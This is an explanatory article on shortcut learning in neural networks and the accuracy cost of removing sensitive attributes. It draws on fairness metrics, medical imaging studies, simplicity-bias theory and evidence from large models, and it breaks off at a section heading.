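# Shortcut learning in neural networks and why removing sensitive information can cost accuracy

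## What shortcuts and sensitive information are, and what it means to remove information

Shortcut learning is a common failing of neural networks in which a network relies on a cue that happens to correlate with the right answer in its training data. The network then fails on data where that correlation no longer holds. In data about people, the cue is sometimes a person's sex, race or age. Law and ethics often require that a decision not depend on such characteristics, so developers have built many methods to keep a model from using them. These methods often lower accuracy, and researchers disagree about why.

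In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) trained a network to identify which of 200 activities, such as frying or pedalling, a photograph showed. It was right 44.10% of the time. They then trained it to identify the activity while making it hard for a second network, called an adversary, to predict from the first network's workings whether the photograph showed a man or a woman. Accuracy fell to 42.83%. The drop is small, but any drop is odd. Frying is the same activity whether a man or a woman is doing it, so removing that information ought not to reduce accuracy.

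Men appear in 51.90% of the photographs overall, but individual activities are much less balanced. On average, 61.54% of an activity's photographs show the gender that is more common for that activity. Gender therefore carries some information about the label in this collection, even though it is not part of what the label means. It is harder to decide whether accuracy gained from gender should count, and discussing that question requires defining some terms.

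### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, a program learns from many examples, each with an input (a photograph, an X-ray, a row of a patient's record) and a label, the answer given by a person or a record. Features are the properties of the input that the program can use. A neural network works in stages, which Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, write as X → Z → Ŷ. X is the input and Ŷ is the prediction. Z is the representation, the internal numbers that the network computes from the input and uses to make its prediction. For example, BiomedCLIP, a network for medical images, turns a chest X-ray into 512 numbers, and a small final layer can predict diseases from them.

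Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network's weights until the average error over the n training examples is as small as possible:

minimise (1/n) × Σ loss(prediction, label)

A core feature is part of the intended solution, while a spurious feature is correlated with the label in the data but is not part of what the task is meant to test. This formula does not distinguish between them, because using either one lowers the average.

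The usual test of a trained network does not show whether it relies on a spurious feature. This in-distribution test uses fresh examples from the same source as the training data, so a spurious feature that helped in training helps again. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on in-distribution tests but fails on shifted tests, which use data that differ systematically from the training data. One of the paper's examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia successfully in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's rate of the disease.

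A metal token is plainly spurious. Sex, race and age are less clear-cut because they can be linked to a label for different reasons. In *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) distinguish inherent relations from spurious correlations. Sex is a spurious cue for identifying what someone is doing in a photograph, but it may be a core feature for predicting a disease that is more common in one sex.

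### Groups, rates and scores

Suppose a hospital tests a disease detector on 100 men and 100 women. Sex is the sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic that the decision is not supposed to depend on, and each person's record stores it as a 0 or a 1. If 90 of the men and 10 of the women are taller than 170 centimetres, height is a proxy, an input that partly or wholly reveals the sensitive attribute. Guessing that everyone taller than 170 centimetres is a man and everyone else is a woman would be right for 180 of the 200 people.

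If 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have the disease, the base rates are 40% and 20%. Base rates also differ between groups in real data, such as the cohort of *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, where 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients had a cardiovascular event within three years.

Suppose the detector flags 38 of 100 men, 32 of them ill, and 24 of 100 women, 16 of them ill. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group. The detector violates it because it flags 38% of men and 24% of women. A perfect detector would also violate it, since it would flag 40 men and 20 women. Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. The detector satisfies it because it catches 80% of the ill in both groups (32 of 40 men and 16 of 20 women)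 and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy (6 of 60 men and 8 of 80 women).

Calibration by group means that, for example, 30% of the people in each group who receive a risk of 30% turn out to have the disease. In the example, 84% of flagged men and 67% of flagged women are ill, so no single risk figure can be right for both. Zhao and Gordon restate a theorem of Alexandra Chouldechova's that if base rates differ, an imperfect yes-or-no classifier cannot satisfy equalized odds and also have a flag imply the same probability of disease in both groups. Leaving out an attribute can also make calibration worse. In the cardiovascular cohort, a model without race would understate the risk of a Black patient at the average predicted risk by about three percentage points.

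Much of the medical evidence is reported as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives two ill patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patients scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair an ill patient with a healthy one, and the ill patient scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

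### Four operations under one name

Researchers use "removing" sensitive information to mean deleting an input column, rebalancing or editing the data, erasing the sensitive attribute from the model's representation, or constraining the predictions. A result about one of these operations may not hold for another.

The simplest way to remove a sensitive attribute is to delete its column. Zhao and Gordon call this "fairness through blindness" and point out that the predictions can still be biased, since other inputs may correlate with the attribute. Deletion often barely lowers performance. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), which concerns patients on medication for opioid use disorder, the best of four models has an AUROC of 0.6892 with the race column and 0.6881 without it. However, a model's errors within one group can change even when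 its AUROC barely does. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* reports that deleting race lowered AUROC from 0.8388 to 0.8381 and left overall accuracy the same to four decimal places. Yet the share of Black patients needing admission whom the model correctly identified rose from 43% to 54%, and the false alarm rate among Black patients who did not need admission rose from 7% to 11%.

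If accuracy drops only slightly when race is removed, either race held little useful information or the remaining inputs already supplied it. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) supports the second explanation, at least for lung function. When the inputs included height, adding race cut the average error for Black participants in the UK Biobank by 47.4%. When they also included sitting height, waist circumference and immigration status, adding race cut it by only 24.8%. In NHANES, an American health survey, the benefit of adding race fell from 29.5% to 0.9% once the body measurements were included, then rose to 10.7% with immigration status. Developers can also deliberately replace race with other inputs. According to the review *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a calculator for the chance of a vaginal birth after a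 caesarean performed as well as before when clinical factors such as chronic hypertension replaced race.

Sometimes nothing else in the record can replace a sensitive column. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied a colorectal cancer model whose key input, reported family history, varied in quality by race. Including race improved the model's predictions.

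Proxies are harder to remove from text and images than from tables. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, could still predict job applicants' gender from their biographies 75% to 80% of the time after names, pronouns and titles had been removed. Tong and colleagues tested a network that first scores a photograph for human-readable concepts, such as "a stove" or "a necktie", and then predicts the activity from those scores alone. They deleted the most gendered concepts and retrained the network, and were surprised that it became no fairer. They suggest that the new weights leaked gender through the remaining concepts. When they instead kept the old weights and set the gendered concepts to zero at test time, the predictions revealed slightly less about gender, and accuracy fell by around 0.6%.

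A photograph has no gender column to remove. As Dehdashtian and colleagues note, the attribute is implicit in the pixels and the labels, so removing it from an image model requires one of the other three operations.

Rebalancing changes which examples the network is trained on. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used imSitu, the collection behind the frying and pedalling photographs, and discarded images until each activity had as many men as women. A classifier trained to guess gender from the network's outputs was right 77% of the time before balancing and 75% afterwards. They suspect that unlabelled features are responsible. If children often appear in cooking scenes, and appear more often with women than with men across the whole collection, the network can associate children with cooking and so lean towards "cooking" for women, even when the cooking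 photographs show equal numbers of men and women. The network's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one measure of accuracy, fell from 40.1 to 33.9. Much of that drop may be due to the smaller training set, which shrank from 24,301 images to 14,684.

Editing alters the examples themselves. Wang and colleagues blacked out the whole box around each person, which lowered the F1 score to 22.8, presumably because this also hid objects such as pans and bicycles. Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026), in *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, redrew chest X-rays with a generative network to make the patient's sex ambiguous. Average AUROC over 15 findings fell from 0.802 to 0.776, and to 0.762 when they hid age instead. Sex remained partly recognisable, at an AUROC of 0.83, down from nearly 1. With an older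 type of generator that they retrained for comparison, diagnostic AUROC fell to 0.493, no better than guessing, while sex stayed recognisable at 0.996. Removing information about sex cannot explain that loss, because the information was still there, so a poor removal method can itself damage a model.

Erasure works on the representation. Wang and colleagues attached a critic that tries to predict gender from the internal numbers, and trained the main network to minimise

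task loss − λ × critic's loss

so that the network gains when the critic fails; the constant λ sets how much this matters. The F1 score on imSitu fell from 40.1 to 37.9, and guesses at gender from the outputs fell from 77% to 63% correct. This asks much more than deletion does. No combination of the remaining features may reveal the attribute, including features that the task itself needs. It also matters who is looking. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased sex, race and age from chest X-ray representations with a method that targets what a linear model can read, at a cost of 0.01 to 0.02 in AUROC. On one network, a linear classifier's AUROC for sex then dropped from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small nonlinear network still reached 0.994.

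Constraining the predictions means putting a condition on the outputs without changing the inputs, for instance by penalizing the gap between groups during training. In the hospital example, demographic parity could mean flagging 24 men instead of 38. Even if the detector dropped all six of its false alarms first, it would still have to miss eight ill men it currently flags. The condition must hold whatever the inputs show, whereas deleting inputs imposes no such condition. Erasure can aim for marginal invariance, where the representation has the same distribution in both groups, or class-conditional invariance, where the distributions match among people with the same label. Under marginal invariance, every prediction made from the representation satisfies demographic parity. The converse does not hold, because a model can flag both groups equally often while its representation still reveals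 sex.

Removing sensitive information does not always lower accuracy. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models given standard training on chest X-rays missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and adults under 40. Methods that reweight the groups or adversarially erase information about age closed this gap with a similar AUROC on in-distribution tests. But the fairer models had lower average precision for some findings, and their calibration differed more between groups when the task was to recognise a healthy scan.

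When removing information does lower accuracy, there are four possible explanations. First, the lost accuracy may have come from a shortcut that works only on data like the training data. Second, removal may have discarded real information, either the attribute itself or useful features tied to it. Third, the information the task needs may still be available, but a network trained under a removal method makes worse use of it. Fourth, the labels may come from biased records, so a model that departs from the bias scores lower even where its answer is better.

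## How neural networks come to rely on shortcuts

Many different decision rules can give the right answers on the same training data, and standard training has no way to select the one the developers intended. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that followed this pattern. On pictures that broke it, accuracy fell to chance, because the network had learned to classify the shapes by location.

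At least three rules fitted the training pictures: classifying by location, by shape, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. People would classify by shape, but nothing in the training data makes shape a better rule than the others.

### A taxonomy of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Only some possible rules solve the training data. Only some of those also pass an in-distribution test, and fewer still also pass tests on data from a different distribution.

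| Decision rule | Training data | In-distribution test | Shifted test | Example with stars and moons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | Fails | Fails | Fails | Answer "star" whenever a white pixel appears |
| Overfitting solution | Works | Fails | Fails | Memorise each training picture |
| Shortcut | Works | Works | Fails | Go by location |
| Intended solution | Works | Works | Works | Go by shape |

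Most benchmarks are in-distribution tests, on which a location rule and a shape rule score equally well. A test on shifted data can distinguish the two only if location no longer predicts shape. Varying the size of the stars and moons, for example, would make a rule that counts white pixels fail, but a location rule would still work. One good result on shifted data therefore does not prove that a network has learned the intended solution.

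The intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", as Geirhos and colleagues put it. Hardly anyone would object to a network classifying stars by shape, but whether it should use a patient's age or sex is less clear.

Shortcut learning is much older than neural networks. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) retells the story of Hans, a horse that became famous in 1904 for seeming to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst needed three years to work out that Hans was reacting to small unconscious signals from his trainer. Researchers still call this the Clever Hans effect. Psychologists who study animals call it unintended cue learning. In one of their cases, rats seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by colour but were smelling the paint. In computer vision, the usual older name for the problem is dataset bias.

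### Opportunity and discriminative learning

A network can learn a shortcut only if its training data contains an unintended cue that predicts the correct label. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can do well at finding cows by finding grass. Such a network fails on a cow at the beach, and networks have also labelled empty green hillsides as flocks of sheep. Some cues, such as fine patterns in an image, are almost invisible to people. Collecting more data does not reliably help, because cows spend their time on grass and a collection a hundred times larger is likely to contain the same correlation.

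Neural networks rely on shortcuts partly because of how they are trained. Classifiers usually learn discriminatively, meaning they learn only what separates one class from another. A network that can tell cows from other classes by one cue need not learn their other features. In extreme cases, a network's decision depends on a single predictive pixel. Geirhos and colleagues compare this with the blocking effect in animal learning, in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn a second signal that predicts food equally well.

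Usually several cues would be sufficient, and which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the set of assumptions that make some solutions easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues name four components:

- **Architecture.** The network in the stars-and-moons experiment was fully connected, so it could treat each position in the picture differently. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, could not have taken the location shortcut.
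- **Training data.** Developers can change the examples so that a particular cue no longer predicts the label.
- **Loss function.** Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.
- **Optimisation.** Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps using a few examples at a time, favours simple functions. Large steps favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small steps make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise.

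Nobody fully understands how these components interact, but researchers have worked out in some detail how the loss function and the optimiser favour cues that are easy to learn.

### Why the easier cue wins

Standard training tends to find simple solutions, a tendency called simplicity bias. It often helps, since simple rules tend to carry over to new data. To study how strong the bias is, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. If one number in the input is negative for one class and positive for the other, the boundary needs only one piece, so the feature is simple. If the classes instead alternate in five bands along the line, the boundary needs four pieces.

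Shah and colleagues built data in which one simple feature and many banded ones each predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, so that it no longer matched the label, and checked whether the predictions changed. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network to guessing, while shuffling all the banded features at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could have learned the banded features, since the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy with them after the researchers removed the simple one.

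They found the same with images. Each image had a handwritten zero or one at the top and a photograph of a car or a truck below, and either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks used only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy, but made no use of them when the digit was present.

In a further experiment, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the seven-band features could give 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and reached about 95% on an in-distribution test. Removing that feature would have raised their accuracy by five points. Removing an easy cue can therefore improve a network's accuracy, although removing sensitive information usually reduces it.

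All these data are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the spurious features in real data are simple. They proved that a network with one hidden layer comes to rely on the simple feature in a stripped-down version of their data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined and analyzed this bias more generally for such networks.

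Part of the mechanism lies in the loss function. With cross-entropy and two classes, each training example pulls on the weights with a strength proportional to

1 / (1 + e^m)

where m is the margin, a measure of how confidently the network gives the right answer. An undecided network has m = 0, and the strength is 0.5. Suppose the network learns an easy cue that takes the example to m = 4. The strength is then 0.018, about 28 times weaker. This applies to everything the example could still teach, including a harder cue that the network has not yet learned. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper, introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect and showed how frequent features starve rarer ones.

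Pezeshki and colleagues made the idea precise for a simplified network and two features whose learning is linked. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂ is how much the trained network responds to the weaker one, they proved that

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

When the strong feature is made stronger, the network learns less of the weak one. They illustrate this with a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network trained on the book can score perfectly by reading the arrows. It then makes no errors that would push it to learn chess, even though the book contains everything needed to do so.

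They also measured the effect on Colored MNIST, a collection of red or green handwritten digits in which the task is to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the shifted test. Standard training reached 91.1% accuracy in training and 23.7% on the test, while a network trained on grey digits reached 73.0% on the test. The designers of the task had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the shape of the digits could not give more than 75% accuracy. Colour was therefore the better predictor in training as well as the easier one, and a preference for simple cues isn't needed to explain the result. The experiments by Shah and colleagues are better evidence of such a preference, because their network relied on the less predictive cue.

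Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs so that the network does not become so confident in an easy cue that it stops learning. On Colored MNIST, it lowered training accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0% and raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, although they used test data to tune the method. They also trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. With standard training, the networks were right 94.6% of the time on average but only 40.4% of the time for blond men, the worst-served group. With spectral decoupling, average accuracy was 91.6% and worst-group accuracy was 83.2%. Here the sensitive attribute, gender, is the shortcut, and weakening the network's reliance on it lowered average accuracy by three points.

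### A proof, step by step

The theory of gradient starvation treats the network as nearly linear, but LaBonte and Muthukumar followed a nonlinear two-layer network through all of training in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (June 2026). Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. This function, exclusive-or (XOR), is harder to learn than it looks because neither number predicts the label without the other. The third number is the spurious feature. It equals the label in most examples (the majority group) and is its opposite in a small share λ (the minority group). The remaining numbers are noise.

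Training begins with small random weights. Each neuron has an incoming weight on the third number, which is the spurious feature, and an outgoing weight that sets whether the neuron pushes the prediction up or down. If these two weights have the same sign, the neuron helps to predict the label from the spurious feature. Many neurons start with mismatched signs, but a very short opening phase of training makes the signs match in all of them.

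The weight on the spurious feature then grows exponentially, because each step increases it in proportion to its size. The part of the neuron that detects XOR also grows in proportion to its size, but it starts much smaller. The extra push it gets at each step is smaller by a factor of about √d, which is 10 if the input has 100 numbers and 100 if it has 10,000. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions follow the third number almost entirely. The XOR part has fallen behind, but nothing has slowed its growth yet.

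In the last and longest phase, the spurious feature suppresses XOR. The network now classifies the majority group with a large margin, so these examples barely change the weights. The spurious weight keeps growing, though more slowly, and as it grows, the gradient towards XOR shrinks exponentially. As d increases, accuracy approaches 100% in the majority group and 0% in the minority group, even though the network has seen roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent.

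The proof of this last phase requires λ to shrink as d grows, so that exceptions to the spurious pattern become vanishingly rare. When λ stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a calculation for a single idealised neuron. The spurious weight no longer grows without limit, and the XOR part grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

The rate is 0.40 if 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 if 1% are, so XOR takes more than four times as long to catch up in the second case. In the simulations, with enough exceptions, the network learned XOR and classified both groups well. It also retained the spurious feature, and separate sets of neurons represented the two features.

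Other details of training also affect how strongly networks rely on shortcuts. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that networks trained on Colored MNIST learned colour quickly and the digits only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut, while computing each training step from fewer examples (a smaller batch) weakened it. They also proved that training on all the data at once favours shortcuts and training on small batches favours core features, under assumptions that include the network already having separate parts for the two. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also trained on batches, though large ones, and still learned the shortcut, so small batches may help but not prevent shortcuts in every case.

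### Pneumonia in three hospitals

Two experiments from 2018 did much to persuade researchers that shortcuts matter outside toy problems. The first, reported in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

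Much of the higher figure came from knowing the hospital. A rule that did not use the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's rate of pneumonia had an AUROC of 0.861 on the same mixed test. A network could easily identify the hospital, since one trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal tokens were a strong clue, but most other regions of the image were enough on their own to identify it.

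To test whether the network used the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospital systems, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the systems.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, NIH and Mount Sinai | AUROC, Indiana |
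|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on data from the same hospitals. It did worse in Indiana when those hospitals' pneumonia rates differed than when they were equal. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is consistent with a shortcut.

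The original network seems to have learned more about pneumonia than Geirhos and colleagues (2020) suggest when they write that it predicted the disease without learning much about it. Among Mount Sinai patients alone, where recognising the hospital is no help, its AUROC was 0.805, compared with 0.802 for a network trained only on Mount Sinai data. Among NIH patients, its AUROC was 0.733, compared with 0.750 for a network trained only on NIH data. The network trained on both had apparently learned about as much from the images as the other two, and also used each hospital's pneumonia rate. Even results from one hospital may reflect shortcuts, though. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards, where 41.1% of patients had pneumonia, from those taken in the emergency department, where 32.8% did. Zech and colleagues also mention that a network could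 detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it, a shortcut that would work in many hospitals.

### Texture and shape

In the second experiment, described in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether image networks recognise objects by their shape, as people do. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The team made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and asked people and networks to choose from 16 categories. All the networks had classified the original pictures correctly, so a network that called the altered cat an elephant was not simply unable to recognise cats.

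When people chose either the shape's category or the texture's, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, the figure was 22.1%. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer revealed the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape 81% of the time. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely on either cue, depending on the training data. The new network was also more accurate under most kinds of image distortion.

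But the network trained on painted photographs was worse at classifying ordinary ones. Its five best guesses included the correct category for 82.6% of them, compared with 92.9% for the standard network. Part of that gap may be due to the differences between real photographs and the painted ones it was trained on. Texture is also useful, since an elephant's skin helps to identify an elephant. The standard network's problem was that it largely ignored shape. A network trained on both kinds of picture, and then a little more on the ordinary ones, gained the robustness that comes from using shape without losing the benefit of texture. It reached 93.3% on ordinary photographs, slightly better than the standard network.

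### How much unfairness is shortcut learning

Geirhos and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to fairness, using the example of a hiring tool that Amazon developed. The tool was meant to identify strong candidates from their résumés. It had learned from people's earlier decisions, and it preferred men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges. These details are proxies for gender, and a network that loses one cue to gender can use another.

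Whether Amazon's recruiting tool took a shortcut depends on what it was supposed to predict. Gender was a spurious feature if the task was to find capable people, but it may have been informative if the task was to predict whom Amazon's recruiters would choose, because their decisions favoured men. Testing the tool on new applicants would not show which was the case if the same recruiters supplied the labels, since the tool could pass at a different office and in a different year and still be unfair.

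Geirhos and colleagues write that "some—but not all" problems of unfair decision-making are linked to shortcut learning. Their examples of linked problems include networks that amplify a human bias in the data and networks that do well on the majority but have high error rates for smaller groups. Experiments in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, a 2022 paper, show that a network can also serve one group worse when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because that group's examples are more complex for the network to learn. Removing a cue to group membership would not remove that difference.

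### Shortcuts in large models

Making models larger does not reliably stop them from taking shortcuts. The broadest evidence comes from *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), which tested 194 public models that match images with descriptions, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. It measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, and accuracy in the group where each model did worst on two datasets with known shortcuts. In CelebA, gender is a cue to hair colour, and in UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, suggest whether a car is a city or a country type.

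The rank correlation between a model's size and its score was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the worst group in UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results were very uneven, with 12 improvements and 13 declines, so it is safer to conclude that size makes no dependable difference than that it does harm. Larger models did do better on UrbanCars pictures where the background and object matched the car, which suggests that they are better at using context, whether or not it is misleading.

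The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful data selection, because models trained on one selected collection averaged 78.7% in the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. But models trained on another selected collection in their results, MetaCLIP2, averaged only 49.7%, so whether selection helps evidently depends on what is selected. The best model reached 86.4%, so a high score on ImageNet need not come with heavy reliance on shortcuts.

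Models that answer questions about images have the same weakness. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that they often rely on an object's usual background, and tests a remedy on LLaVA-1.6, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5. *MVI-Bench* (2025), a test of such models on misleading images, attributes part of their difficulty to training that supplies the right answers without reasons. The labels in the stars and moons example also gave answers without reasons.

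Language models often take shortcuts by skipping a step. Some questions are meant to require combining two facts, but the words of the question may be so closely associated with the answer that the model can skip one of the facts. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), performance drops by nearly a factor of three when researchers remove such direct associations. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reproduces the effect in small models trained on arithmetic. For certain values of one input, the final answer is very likely to be 0 whatever the intermediate result, and the models skipped the intermediate step more often on those problems.

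The most capable models take similar shortcuts on hard science questions. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) examined solutions in which a model reached the correct answer without the reasoning the question was meant to test. One question gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes whose product it was. Rather than deriving them, a model estimated their size from the number's sixth root and tried primes near 200,162 until a set fitted. Such solutions made up 2.2% of those for common mathematics problems, 28.3% for Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. They accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers marked correct, depending on the model, with GPT-5.5 at 21.0%.

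These figures come from an automatic judge that agreed with human experts in about 75% of cases. It flagged 32.4% of solutions and the experts flagged 35.2%, so the totals are more reliable than the individual judgments. Trial and error also differs from the shortcuts in image models because its answer is correct and the model has often checked it. It fails only when the model cannot search for an answer or cannot check one.

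Ren and colleagues then told a model to avoid such methods and to decline to answer without a valid derivation. Its accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. They interpret the drop mainly as a correction to a score that shortcuts had inflated. But the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%, so 6.0 of the 13.3 percentage points lost had come from sound reasoning and 7.3 from shortcuts.

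## The view that the lost accuracy was never real

A model can score as well on an in-distribution test by using a shortcut as by using the intended solution. On this view, a model that stops using a shortcut loses points it should never have had, and its lower score is a more accurate measure of its ability. Ren and colleagues interpret most of the drop in their mathematics results this way.

The inflation can be very large. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to tell dark red squares from bright ones. In 98% of the training pictures, the brightness of the background also indicated the answer. The network was right on 97.5% of validation pictures that followed the same pattern, but on only 51.1% of test pictures in which the background did not indicate the answer, barely better than guessing.

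The argument holds only when the cue adds nothing to the core features. Banning a cue never raises the best possible score on an in-distribution test, because a model that may use every cue can always match one that may use only some. The ban lowers that score only if the cue adds information. In the squares data it adds none, because the brightness of the square determines the label, and a network that had learned the intended rule would lose nothing by ignoring the background. Medical images usually leave some doubt about the diagnosis, so any cue that correlates with the label can improve the guess.

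### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air enters the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is visible on later X-rays, so many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" also show one. A network that detects drains can score well on such data, but it finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. It is least useful for a patient whose lung has just collapsed and who has no drain yet.

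In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) measured how far this shortcut can mislead a network. They used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays that does not record drains, so they trained a separate network to detect drains and kept only the X-rays on which its predictions were most confident. They then selected training data in which 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of patients without a collapsed lung.

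Their test data contained equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and disease, which they divided into two sets. In the aligned set, the drain gives the right answer: the ill patients have drains and the healthy ones do not. In the misaligned set, the ill patients have no drain and the healthy ones do. ("Healthy" here means only that the lung has not collapsed.)

A network with standard training had an AUROC of 0.995 on the aligned set and 0.23 on the misaligned set. The second figure means that when an ill patient without a drain was compared to a healthy patient with one, the network gave the healthy patient the higher score 77% of the time. Kina and Petersen then left the network unchanged but adjusted its scores separately for patients with and without drains, and the AUROC became 0.73 on both sets. The two test sets contained only 100 images in total, so the exact figures are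 uncertain, but sampling error cannot explain a gap as large as the one between 0.995 and 0.23.

These figures also show why the adjustment would look harmful on an ordinary test. In data like the training set, about 56% of the pairs of ill and healthy patients that AUROC compares are aligned (0.75 × 0.75) and 6% are misaligned (0.25 × 0.25). In the remaining pairs, both patients have a drain or neither does, and the adjustment does not change which of them ranks higher. The overall AUROC would therefore change by about

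0.56 × (0.73 − 0.995) + 0.06 × (0.73 − 0.23) ≈ −0.12

If drains and disease were unrelated, each kind of pair would make up 25% of the total, and the same adjustment would raise the AUROC by about 0.06. Whether the adjustment lowers accuracy depends entirely on how often drains and disease occur together in the test data.

### Shortcuts as a calibration problem

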